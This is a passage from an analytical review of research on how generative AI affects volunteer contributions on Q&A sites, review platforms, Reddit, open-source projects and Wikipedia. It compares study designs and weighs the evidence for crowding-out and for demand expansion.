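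The ban also removed too little competition to be a good test of intrinsic crowding-out. If AI wrote about one answer in 28, a volunteer would hardly notice the ban. Answers per question would stay the same if people replaced every AI answer, and fall by 3.6% if they replaced none. The 95% confidence interval for the change across all communities runs from about −12% to +10%, so the data can't distinguish between these cases.

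The size of the rise in questions is also surprising, because few askers would have noticed that one answer in 28 had gone. Ma and colleagues argue that the announcement itself signalled a commitment to human answers and attracted people who wanted them. They found the increase only in communities where people had already been discussing AI, which supports this explanation. But many askers never read a site's policy discussions, and such a large effect from an announcement would be remarkable.

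### Why quick solutions became rarer

Ma and colleagues' comparison of communities where AI was more and less reliable suggests that the extra questions did not simply overwhelm the volunteers, because the communities with the largest increase kept up. The researchers collected 1,612 older questions with accepted answers, had ChatGPT answer them, and asked two people to rate its answers. In communities where ChatGPT did badly, questions rose by 0.224 on the log scale after a ban, but the share with a quickly accepted answer hardly changed. Where it did well, that share fell by 5.1 percentage points, even though questions did not clearly increase.

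Losing AI as a writing aid explains this pattern better. After a ban, volunteers who had been using ChatGPT to draft decent answers in two minutes either wrote their own or didn't answer.

But the answers the detector flagged are too few to explain the whole estimated decline. In a non-technical community, 100 questions received about 129 answers, of which perhaps 5 came from AI. Even if askers had quickly accepted all 5 and nobody replaced them, the share would have fallen by 5 points, less than the estimated 6.7. The difference is within the margin of error. If it is real, either volunteers were using AI in ways the detector missed or something else slowed them down.

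People may have been writing more demanding posts. In non-technical communities, both questions and answers became longer and more subjective after the bans and used more words about social life. Effort per answer may therefore have risen even though the number of answers per question did not. However, more experienced users were also posting a larger share of both questions and answers, so the change could reflect who was writing rather than individuals trying harder.

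### Studies that found fewer posts

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied bans in the same network and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found fewer questions and answers, lower quality in both, and fewer resolved questions. Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, in *Unraveling the Impact*, also found fewer questions and answers when they compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a programming forum on Reddit.

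| | Ma and colleagues | Wang and Zheng | Borwankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a ban | 15 small communities | Stack Exchange forums, dominated by Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow |
| Comparison | 85 communities without a ban | Forums without a ban | AskProgramming |
| Method | Matching and difference-in-differences | Generalized synthetic control | Difference-in-differences |
| Questions | Up | Down | Down |
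| Answers | Same number per question | Down | Down |

The difference in samples is the most likely explanation. Ma and colleagues described Wang and Zheng's sample as dominated by Stack Overflow. Their own sample can't include Stack Overflow, because no community in it had more than about 525 questions in a week, while Stack Overflow had tens of thousands of posts.

Stack Overflow banned AI answers five days after ChatGPT's release, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate. The site would have lost questions to ChatGPT even without the ban. A comparison group can correct for this only if ChatGPT would have hurt it equally, and neither comparison group is likely to meet that condition. ChatGPT was particularly useful for programming, so a forum about cooking or law would have lost fewer questions. AskProgramming is on Reddit, where Burtch and colleagues found no decline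 in developer communities after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow would therefore look worse than either group even if the ban had no effect.

Wang and Zheng's method is more flexible than ordinary difference-in-differences, but it doesn't solve this problem. Generalized synthetic control uses data from before the ban to estimate how strongly each forum responds to shared influences. If Stack Overflow's activity usually swings twice as much as other forums', the method predicts a 20% fall there when the others fall by 10%. But ChatGPT had been out for only five days before the ban, which is too short a time to estimate how strongly a forum responds to it. The choice of sites probably matters more than the method. Ma and colleagues also tried estimators that predict what would have happened without a ban, and their results held.

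The period a study covers could also affect its results. In late May 2023 the company behind Stack Exchange told moderators to stop suspending users for posting AI content (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025, *AI Didn't Start the Fire*). Moderators went on strike in June and called on other users to join them, and some people stopped contributing. Ma and colleagues' data end in April, before these events. A study that continued into the summer would mix the effect of the ban with the effects of weaker enforcement and the strike, both of which could lower the quantity or quality of posts.

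The studies may conflict less than they seem. Ma and colleagues' confidence interval for science and technology runs from about 9% fewer questions to 24% more, so a modest fall in technical communities is compatible with their results.

### Worse replacements or weaker answers?

Wang and Zheng suggest that a ban can lower quality indirectly. People replace some of the missing AI answers with even worse answers of their own. Askers then see fewer and poorer answers, so they post fewer good questions.

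They infer the first step from averages. Suppose a forum has eight human answers with an average score of 5 and two AI answers with an average of 3, for an overall average of 4.6. Deleting the AI answers should raise the average to 5. If the forum instead ends up with nine answers averaging 4.5, and the scores of the original eight have not changed, the new answer must have scored 0.5.

If this is right, it is direct evidence that AI had been displacing some human answers, although not very good ones. But the other eight answers may well have changed. Volunteers who had been checking or polishing their work with ChatGPT might write worse answers without it, and some of the best volunteers might have left for other reasons. The average would then fall even if nobody had written answers to replace the AI ones.

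### Longer answers on Stack Overflow

Borwankar and colleagues found that answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive after the ban, relative to those on AskProgramming. The Stack Overflow answers also received more upvotes. The wording of questions did not change, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

Some of these changes could occur even if nobody wrote differently. Shan and colleagues found that the answers their detector flagged were shorter, easier to read and slightly less popular than other answers to the same questions. Removing such answers would raise the average length, complexity and popularity of answers. It would not make their average tone more positive, because the flagged answers were, if anything, slightly more positive than the others. The change in tone therefore suggests that people changed how they wrote, though the detector surely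 flagged many answers that people wrote themselves.

An experiment with 440 participants supports that interpretation. Borwankar and colleagues gave people a scenario in which a site restricted AI content, and found that contributors compensated by displaying more of their own knowledge. This would be a kind of competitive effort, since readers who expect a human answer may judge the person who wrote it. On Stack Overflow, though, the number of answers also fell, so total effort may have fallen even if effort per answer rose.

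### What a ban can't isolate

A ban on AI answers removes competing answers, which should encourage volunteers, but it takes away a tool that some of them use, which makes answering harder. If the two effects are equally strong, the number of human answers stays the same, and motivation appears not to matter even if it does. A ban also does little to reduce diversion, since people can still use ChatGPT elsewhere.

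A small experiment on Stack Overflow avoids some of these problems. The site showed one group of users a banner reminding them that it did not allow AI answers. Stack Exchange (2024) reported fewer posts flagged as AI-generated in this group and no significant change in answer rates. Perhaps people who would have pasted in a chatbot's answer wrote their own instead, or disguised the chatbot's better. Either way, the test concerns people who were tempted to use AI, so it doesn't show how other volunteers respond when there are fewer AI answers.

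A site could test whether seeing AI answers discourages its volunteers by hiding those answers from a random half of them, while leaving its rules on using AI unchanged. If that half then answered more questions than the other half, seeing AI answers must have been discouraging them.

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that activity increased after the art site Graffiti Kingdom's ban. Art sites have no askers, so more questions can't explain the increase. This makes it better evidence that a ban can encourage contributors, though the artists may have been responding more to the site's declared support for them than to reduced competition.

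### Paying for scarce work instead

Because bans seem to slow answers down most where AI is reliable, Ma and colleagues suggest that sites could allow AI answers to simple questions and reserve complex or personal ones for people. Stack Exchange has itself experimented with AI-written answers through an "Answer Assistant", which Techzine describes as an attempt to reduce the number of unanswered questions.

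Reserving questions for people still requires someone to detect AI. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a payment scheme that does not require detection. If a platform without a detector paid by volume, creators could earn more by uploading AI work in bulk. The scheme can instead pay more for types of content that are in short supply, whether a person or an AI made them.

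In the model, each creator can make one piece by hand, at a cost, or generate one with AI for free. Handmade work is always of the type the creator likes, while AI output is a random draw from the types the AI tends to produce. A piece earns its creator

$$V = (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the share of the audience that wants this type, $q$ is the amount of it on the site, and $\gamma$ is the site's share of the revenue. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much scarcity raises earnings. These earnings can be money or a social reward such as likes.

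Suppose 60% of an art site's visitors and creators like portraits and 40% like trains, but the AI produces 90% portraits and 10% trains. Set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and count earnings after the site's cut, so $1-\gamma$ drops out. If everyone uses AI, a portrait earns √(0.6/0.9), or 0.82, and a train picture earns √(0.4/0.1), or 2. An AI user can expect to earn 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.93. A train enthusiast could earn 2 by drawing a train herself, but if the work costs her 1.2, she is left with 0.8, which is less than 0.93, so she uses AI as well.

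Now the site adds a bonus of 0.5 for every train picture. Drawing one by hand is worth 1.3, while using AI is worth 0.98, because AI produces a train only one time in ten. Some enthusiasts start drawing, which makes trains less scarce. The two options become equally attractive once about 12% of the enthusiasts draw by hand.

Chaimanowong shows that a well-designed payment scheme can raise both human output and the site's profit. But if the site in this example split revenue equally with its creators, the bonuses would cost about three times what it gained from the extra engagement. The model also leaves out enjoyment and the wish to help, so it can't show whether payment would weaken those motives, as Frey and Jegen's theory suggests it might.

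The scheme depends most heavily on the assumption that AI users can't choose what they get. But someone who wants a picture of a train can ask an image generator for one and collect the bonus with little work. Chaimanowong argues that customizing AI output takes effort too, and treats people who do so as a separate group outside the model. On a question-and-answer site, though, the assumption fails completely, because users can give the AI the question as its prompt. A reward for answering neglected questions would go to people who paste in a chatbot's answer as readily as to experts who write their own.

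## AI summaries placed above human contributions: hotel reviews and Reddit

Some sites use AI to summarise what people have written and put the summary first. A hotel's page, for example, may show a paragraph about the rooms, the noise and the breakfast above the guests' reviews. The summary depends on the reviews, so it doesn't compete with them the way an AI image competes with a drawing. But a guest who finds her complaint already in the summary may see no reason to repeat it. A summary can also lead readers to a discussion they would otherwise have missed, and some may join in.

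The two main studies had opposite results. Hotels received fewer reviews after TripAdvisor introduced summaries, while more people commented on Reddit after Google began summarising its discussions.

### Fewer hotel reviews

In November 2023, TripAdvisor began showing AI summaries at the top of some hotels' review pages. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Review Summary*, studied 619 of these hotels in Texas, California and New York. They compared each hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor with its reviews on Expedia, which had no summaries, from three months before the launch to three months after. This comparison controls for changes at the hotel itself, such as a renovation or a new manager, because they should affect its reviews on both sites.

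| Change relative to Expedia | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | −18% | −22% to −14% |
| Average length | −4% | −8% to 0% |
| Average rating (out of 5) | +0.056 | +0.007 to +0.105 |

The drop in review length could be due to chance, but the drop in the number of reviews is too large for that. It is less certain that the summaries caused this second drop. They appeared on one site at one time, so a change in how often either site asked guests for reviews that winter could have produced the same result.

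TripAdvisor also chose which hotels got a summary. Each summary in the data draws on at least 20 recent reviews, with an average of 65. If the site picked hotels that had recently received unusually many reviews, regression to the mean would lower their review counts on TripAdvisor but not on Expedia. Cheng and colleagues report no sign of diverging trends in the three months before the launch, but that is a short period to judge by.

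### Has the summary already made the point?

Cheng and colleagues explain the drop in reviews by substitution, meaning that guests don't write because the summary already covers what they would have said. If so, reviews should fall most where the summary is most useful. They fell by 22% where the summary drew on many reviews and by 13% where it drew on few. They also fell more where the summary was easy to read, and more at hotels with fewer than four stars, where travellers have less other information about quality. All three differences fit substitution, although the first would also fit regression to the mean.

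The researchers also suggest that the summaries weakened intrinsic motivation, citing a fall of 3.9 percentage points in the share of reviews from experienced reviewers and 0.8 points in the share of unsolicited reviews. But experienced reviewers and others both wrote less, by similar amounts (coefficients of −0.118 and −0.094). The number of solicited reviews also fell, even though people who write because they were asked presumably have less intrinsic motivation to lose.

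Most of the missing reviews were not strongly negative, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that they were because the share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a hotel would have received 100 reviews, 10 of them strongly negative. It now receives 82, of which 8.8%, or about 7, are strongly negative. It has lost about 3 strongly negative reviews and 15 others. The share fell because strongly negative reviews declined by a larger percentage than other reviews.

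The smaller share of strongly negative reviews helps explain the higher ratings. If those reviews give one star and the rest average 4.3, a 1.2-percentage-point drop in their share raises the average rating by about 0.04, which is most of the observed increase.

*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same four researchers, offers a different explanation for the higher ratings. Summaries help travellers choose hotels that suit them, so fewer guests have a bad stay. If so, some angry reviews are missing because fewer guests were angry, and this part of the decline is unrelated to motivation.

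### Do reviewers imitate the summary?

Cheng and colleagues also propose a learning mechanism, in which people who still write reviews copy the summary's style. The summaries are mostly positive and rather general, so imitation could make reviews shorter and ratings higher. Among 89,349 reviews, those written after the summaries launched were closer to the summary in topic, sentiment, length and reading difficulty. The changes were small; the gap in length, for example, narrowed by about 2% of the average summary's length. The wording of reviews also became less concrete.

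The researchers attribute the imitation mainly to inexperienced reviewers. However, topic similarity rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.006 among inexperienced reviewers and 0.005 among experienced ones. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the experienced group is smaller. The increase could also have a mechanical cause. If TripAdvisor updated its summaries after the launch, later reviews would resemble them because the AI had drawn on those reviews.

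The second hotel paper reports no imitation, and studies of other sites found that reviewers try to be different. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, studied two Chinese travel platforms. After summaries of review text alone appeared, a larger share of reviewers added photos, and text-only reviews became more original. After summaries of both text and photos appeared, reviewers shifted towards text alone, and the photos they did post became more original. Reviews on Amazon also became more diverse after summaries arrived, according to a 2025 working paper by Yi Su and colleagues whose abstract appears in a research roundup by Lewis (2026), in *Selling Advice*.

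This is still compatible with substitution. If guests who would only have repeated the summary stay silent, the remaining reviews become more varied even if nobody changes how they write. But the shifts between text and photos suggest that some people do change what they contribute.

### More reviews on Amazon

The decline seen in hotel reviews does not occur everywhere. *Amplifying or Muting?* (Sun and Tong, 2026) compared similar women's sweaters on Amazon with and without AI summaries. The summaries increased the number of later reviews and had no clear effect on ratings. The increase was larger for products with controversial reviews, perhaps because a summary of a disagreement leaves reviewers more to add.

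The difference may arise because Amazon sells the products its customers review. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) found that summaries increased purchases in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com. More buyers means more people who can write a review, so total reviews can rise even if each buyer is less likely to write one. A traveller who reads about a hotel on TripAdvisor may book it on Expedia and leave her review there. This would reduce TripAdvisor's share of reviews and raise Expedia's, making the summaries seem to discourage reviewing more than they did. Researchers would need the number of reviews per purchase to find out whether buyers had become less willing to write.

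The Trip.com summaries also led users to look at more hotels and read fewer detailed reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 Americans product descriptions, Amazon-style summaries and customer reviews in different orders. Summaries swayed people more when they came first, but customer reviews had a similar influence in either position. So summaries seem to shrink a reviewer's audience without reducing her influence on the people who do read her review.

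### Google's summaries and Reddit

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers at the top of its search results, with links to their sources. They reached all American users in May 2024 and six more countries, including India and the United Kingdom, on 15 August. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied the effect of these summaries on Reddit, a discussion site with many separate communities. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but does not allow AI Overviews to cite them, so the researchers used these communities as the comparison group.

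They followed 70,683 ordinary and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025, treating 15 August 2024 as the start of the effect. Relative to adult communities, daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Since the two increases were nearly equal, the extra comments came from more people commenting rather than from each person commenting more. This looks like demand expansion and doesn't show that existing members became more motivated. They found no clear change in the number of new posts, so the additional commenters mostly joined existing discussions.

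### How reliable is the 12%?

Adult communities are a questionable benchmark. They were much smaller to begin with, and part of the estimated effect comes from their decline:

| Comments per community per day | Before 15 August 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The estimate of 12.6 extra comments, or 12.0%, assumes that without AI Overviews an ordinary community would also have lost 3.4 comments a day. If it would instead have lost the same percentage as an adult community, the effect would be about 20 comments. If it would not have declined at all, the effect would be 9.2.

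The two kinds of community also have different members, with about 98% of people who take part in adult communities not appearing in ordinary ones. The two groups may therefore react to different events. The American presidential election in November 2024, for example, probably brought many more comments to ordinary communities. Comments there peaked in February 2025. Leaving out that month only lowers the estimate to 11.2%, but an election and a change of government can affect discussion for much longer.

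Google began a broad revision of its search rankings on 15 August 2024, the same day the study uses as its starting point, and finished it on 3 September (*August 2024 core update*, 2024). If this revision moved ordinary Reddit communities up the results more than adult ones, it could have brought in new commenters even if AI Overviews had no effect. Zhang, Cui and Zhang found no jump in comments after a similar revision in March 2024, but they looked at only 30 days on either side. They also found a 10.1% increase when they used the American launch in May as the starting point, but that estimate averages over the months after August too, so it does not rule out the ranking change as an explanation.

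Finally, the gap between the two groups was already changing before August. The researchers attribute the change in May and June to the American launch, but a change in the number of commenters was detectable from March. In their sensitivity test, the effect on comments is no longer distinguishable from zero if later departures from parallel trends exceed 30% of the largest earlier one, and the limit for commenters is 50%. An increase on Reddit is plausible, but a modest unrelated trend could explain it.

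### When the search page can answer follow-up questions

Zhang, Cui and Zhang expected AI Overviews to help some communities more than others. A summary can give the result of a football match, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may prefer to read the whole discussion. They used a language model to sort communities into fact-based ones, where the posts alone provide most of the value, and experience-based ones, where the comments matter.

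They then extended the data to December 2025 to include the global launch of AI Mode on 21 August. AI Mode is a version of Google search that lets people ask the AI follow-up questions. The table shows the estimated daily gains per community, relative to adult communities of the same type.

| | Before AI Mode | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, fact-based | +7.7 | +4.8 |
| Comments, experience-based | +17.2 | +4.6 |
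| Commenters, fact-based | +3.5 | +1.8 |
| Commenters, experience-based | +9.8 | +4.4 |

Experience-based communities gained more than twice as many comments at first, but later lost this advantage. Their advantage in number of commenters shrank by 59%. By November 2025, the effect across all communities combined was indistinguishable from zero.

The initial advantage may be weak evidence that the type of content matters, because the gains are absolute numbers and discussion communities are likely to have more comments to begin with. If they had 2.2 times as many, gains of 17.2 and 7.7 would be the same percentage increase.

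The timing only partly supports AI Mode as the cause of the decline. The gains held steady until July 2025 and fell after AI Mode's global launch, but Americans had begun to get access in May. The study also does not measure how many people used AI Mode. If AI Mode caused the decline, AI Overviews had been sending people to Reddit partly because the summaries were too limited to satisfy them.

### Why the effects might differ

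Hotel reviewers mostly write for strangers who will never reply. Someone who writes a review to warn other travellers has less reason to do so once the summary contains the warning. Someone who comments on Reddit may want a conversation, which a summary can't provide, and newcomers give them more people to talk to. This difference in motives would also fit the earlier finding that Reddit's developer communities did not shrink after ChatGPT's release.

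But Reddit's fact-based communities gained commenters too, so people's desire for conversation can't be the whole explanation. Where readers find the summary may matter more. TripAdvisor shows its summaries to people who are already on the site, whereas Google can send people to Reddit who weren't looking for it.

Even a summary with links does not help every source. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where AI Overviews were not yet standard. After AI Overviews launched in the United States, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. An earlier version of the study estimated a drop of about 15%, which is the figure Zhang, Cui and Zhang cite. The study did not measure edits, so it does not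 show that volunteers wrote less.

Zhang, Cui and Zhang attribute the difference between Wikipedia and Reddit to Wikipedia's factual content. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that it also arose because citations in AI Overviews gave Reddit more new visibility than they gave Wikipedia. Wikipedia already ranked near the top of search results, while Reddit, one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most, often did not.

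Experiments with summaries inside a discussion support the idea that placement matters. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) added AI summaries to conversations on simulated social media sites. People wrote better comments that were more similar to the summaries, but they engaged less with the threads. Reddit might therefore lose comments if it put summaries above its discussions, even though many of its users come to talk.

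## Volunteers who check submissions: open source, Wikipedia and forum moderators

Shared projects also depend on people who decide which contributions to accept. Open-source maintainers read each proposed change to the code (a "pull request") and accept or reject it. Wikipedia's editors check one another's additions, and moderators check forum posts. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that all successful projects of this kind review contributions, because some do more harm than good.

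A maintainer has to read an AI-written pull request to find out whether it is any good, whereas an artist can scroll past AI images. A flood of submissions therefore makes the maintainer's work more demanding as well as less rewarding.

### What a useful submission costs

Suppose a maintainer spends 15 minutes reviewing each pull request and thinks a useful one is worth an hour of her time. If half are useful, she finds one every 30 minutes on average and is glad to review. If the share falls to one in ten, finding one takes 150 minutes, and she has reason to stop. Reviewing is worth her time only if at least one in four is useful.

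A larger audience could bring back the artist who had lost likes, but more submissions of the same mixed quality don't help the maintainer. What helps is recognising bad ones quickly or reviewing everything faster:

| Minutes of reviewing per useful submission | One in two useful | One in ten useful |
|---|---|---|
| Every review takes 15 minutes | 30 | 150 |
| Useless submissions take only 3 minutes | 18 | 42 |
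| An AI tool shortens every review by 40% | 18 | 90 |

Generative AI makes quick rejection harder, because a worthless submission can now be as long and polished as a careful one.

### AI-written pull requests

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers flagged as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. The number of flagged pull requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. Submitters disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases.

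The low acceptance rate is partly a result of the sampling, since maintainers are unlikely to flag AI-written code they want to keep. The rise could also be partly due to maintainers using the label more readily. The study counts submissions, so it can't show whether maintainers now review less.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of these large projects named burnout as their main worry. The estimate includes good AI-written code as well as bad code of any origin. Even if one in four pull requests were useless, a maintainer would review an average of only 1.33 for each useful one, compared with ten in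 the example. For an average project, the total number of submissions may matter more than the proportion of bad ones.

Three in four maintainers said they also used AI to help vet submissions, for example to summarise a change or look for logic errors. People who use AI reported that it cut their review time by more than 40%. A 40% saving would offset a two-thirds increase in submissions. But these are people's own estimates, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

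The evidence on motivation comes mainly from maintainers' own accounts. Lamb helps maintain several Apache Software Foundation data-processing projects. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he writes that he used to enjoy reviewing because it helped his projects and taught him new techniques. But in the year before he wrote, the number and size of pull requests had overwhelmed him, and some contributors opened more than ten in a day. He found it even more demotivating that his comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he learned little from them.

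Lamb used to give priority to newcomers because the projects needed programmers and teaching people helped build the community. He now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. His account is a clear first-hand description of intrinsic crowding-out, including a loss of enjoyment as well as usefulness. But he is only one person, and he is redirecting his effort rather than leaving.

Others describe a similar loss. Wasser (2026) reports in *When the Human Disappears* that fifteen maintainers discussed AI for more than two hours at the EuroPython conference in 2026 and kept returning to the loss of human connection. People who chose to attend may well have been more troubled by the subject than most.

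### Limits on who can submit

In June 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub began letting projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and projects can exempt contributors they trust (GitHub, 2026). Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The cap is meant to make contributors choose their best changes and so do part of the checking themselves.

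The same announcement quotes a maintainer of the AI project AutoGPT: "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." This is consistent with the flood having discouraged reviewers and the cap having made reviewing worthwhile again. However, GitHub chose the quotation to promote its own feature, and the announcement gives no figures on reviewing before and after the cap.

A cap also can't stop many strangers from sending one bad pull request each, or one person from sending them to many projects. GitHub has gone further by letting projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this reduces the volume but doesn't solve the problem of trust, since attackers have released malicious code from accounts that projects already trusted. Excluding strangers also makes it harder for a project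 to find future maintainers.

### Two floods at curl

curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It used to pay people who reported security flaws, and low-quality AI reports became a serious burden in 2025. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to discourage such reports (Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). The project also moved its reporting to GitHub, then returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

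The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the total kept growing. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI. The end of the payments may have driven away people who were guessing for money. But maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the change.

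By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day (Stenberg's *The pressure*, 2026). The team confirms 15% to 16% of them, so it handles between six and seven reports for each real vulnerability, about the same as in 2024. But it now has four to five times as many reports to check and flaws to repair and announce.

Stenberg wrote that he had responded by working more than ever, because he felt responsible for the software and took pride in it, but that he might soon have to cut his hours. This looks like demand expansion, though on a scale that can exhaust people. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, so his hours are a poor guide to what unpaid volunteers would do. Still, he describes curl as both his job and his hobby, and says he works on it primarily because he loves it.

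The reports also kept Stenberg from reviewing pull requests, for which he apologised to curl's mailing list in June. The project then refused all vulnerability reports, except those from customers with paid support contracts, from 1 July to 3 August so that its maintainers could rest. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that they might use some of the time to fix bugs or write new code, which he called "fun stuff". The maintainers went beyond complaining and withdrew effort, but the break was planned and temporary.

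Meanwhile, AI tools had become useful to the maintainers under pressure. In Stenberg's experience, AI reviewers often find another problem or two after human reviewers have finished, but they catch different things and can't replace people. AI scans of curl's code also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Such tools can improve the software without reducing the maintainers' workload, because somebody still has to judge each finding.

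### When users stop contacting the maintainer

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of nearly the opposite danger. In "vibe coding", a person describes the software she wants and an AI agent builds it, often from open-source packages she never hears of. She doesn't read the documentation, report bugs or thank anyone. Maintainers may then have more users but get less of the recognition, job offers and paid work that users once brought.

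In the model, a developer pays to build a project, learns how good it is and then decides whether to share it. Sharing has a fixed cost, $\tau$, for documentation and upkeep. The developer earns a reward $\bar\pi$ from each user who interacts with the project directly and nothing from users who go through an AI agent. If a share $v$ of users rely on agents, the average reward per user is $\bar\pi(1-v)$.

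The weakest project that anyone shares just covers its cost $\tau$. With the researchers' preferred assumptions about how unequal projects are, the average shared project earns twice as much, $2\tau$. With the number of users set to 1, dividing the total reward by this average gives the number of shared projects:

$$m_s = \frac{\bar\pi(1-v)}{2\tau}$$

If 70% of users switch to agents, the number of shared projects therefore falls by 70%. AI also makes new software cheaper to build, which works in the other direction. Entering $v=0.7$ and the preferred parameter values into the paper's formulas shows how the two effects compare:

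| Change from a world without vibe coding | Only developers use AI | Users rely on agents too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects shared | none | −70% |
| Average quality of shared projects | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The average reward per user could fall by only about 11% without reducing the number of people who start projects. If all rewards depended on use, a user who relied on an agent would have to bring a developer at least 84% of the reward a direct user brings. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with the developers whose packages their agents use.

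The result depends heavily on the assumption that users who rely on agents bring no benefit to a project, and on parameters that are hard to measure. For instance, the researchers found no direct estimate of how easily users switch between open-source packages, so they used one from a study of video games.

The model also leaves out the pleasure of programming. If every developer enjoyed sharing enough to cover half its cost, twice as many projects would be shared at the start, but the number would still fall by 70%. Only people whose enjoyment covers the whole cost would keep sharing whatever their users did. Many volunteers may enjoy it that much, since nearly all the open-source contributors surveyed by Gerosa and colleagues took part at least partly for fun.

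The model is theoretical and does not measure how maintainers have reacted. Koren and colleagues' main example is Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages. Its creator reported that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using the tool. This shows that use can grow while income falls, but not that anyone stopped contributing.

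A maintainer can also have too little contact with users and too many submissions at the same time. An agent may help a user who would otherwise have asked the maintainer, then write a pull request that she has to check. She then hears from more accounts but from fewer people who are interested in her answer.

### Wikipedia's rules

Editors of the English Wikipedia have also tried to reduce the time spent on checking. In August 2025 they adopted a rule that lets administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that a chatbot wrote it and nobody checked it, such as references to sources that don't exist. In the maintainer example, this is like cutting the time spent checking a useless submission from 15 minutes to 3.

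In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copyediting of one's own text and for translation. They said that AI-generated text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Supporters of faster deletion had also argued that people can generate an article in seconds, while others need much longer to check it.

These rules show that editors considered AI text a burden, but not that they had begun to edit less.

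### Moderators who must guess who wrote a post

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) reports interviews from the summer of 2023 with 15 volunteer moderators of Reddit communities that restricted AI content. Three said that AI content had increased their workload. A moderator from r/AskHistorians, where people answer history questions in depth, said that users could post an AI answer in moments but moderators had to read all of it to judge it.

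Moderators also worried about accusing an innocent person, so they sometimes watched an account for a while before acting. Detection software helped only a little. A moderator of a creative-writing community said that one tool had flagged every poem as AI-generated. Another moderator thought that low-effort AI posts could discourage people from sharing original work. This is the crowding-out argument, but the moderator was giving an opinion, not reporting that anyone had left.

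The rules seemed to help, as seven of the 15 moderators said that AI posts became less common after their community introduced the rules. Lloyd and colleagues had no independent count to confirm this, and moderators may have been missing more of the posts. The interviews also took place in ChatGPT's first year, when AI text was easier to recognise, and covered only communities that already objected to it.

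More recent evidence on moderators is even more limited. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of knowledge-sharing sites and interviewed 11 people in 2025, only one of whom was a moderator. He said moderators were "stretched thin" and he couldn't promise the posts he approved came from people. A second moderator withdrew from the study because he had decided to leave his community, but Pang and colleagues don't report that AI was the reason.

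The survey respondents recalled posting fewer comments, questions and answers since generative AI appeared, with answers falling least. The survey relied on people's memories of their own posting and didn't measure how much moderators work.

Another interviewee, who wrote content and strongly opposed AI, resented deals between platforms and AI companies. He felt betrayed that a platform could sell work he had done for free. The moderator was more relaxed about money, and joked that nobody would refuse to do more moderating if the platform earned more and gave moderators a share.
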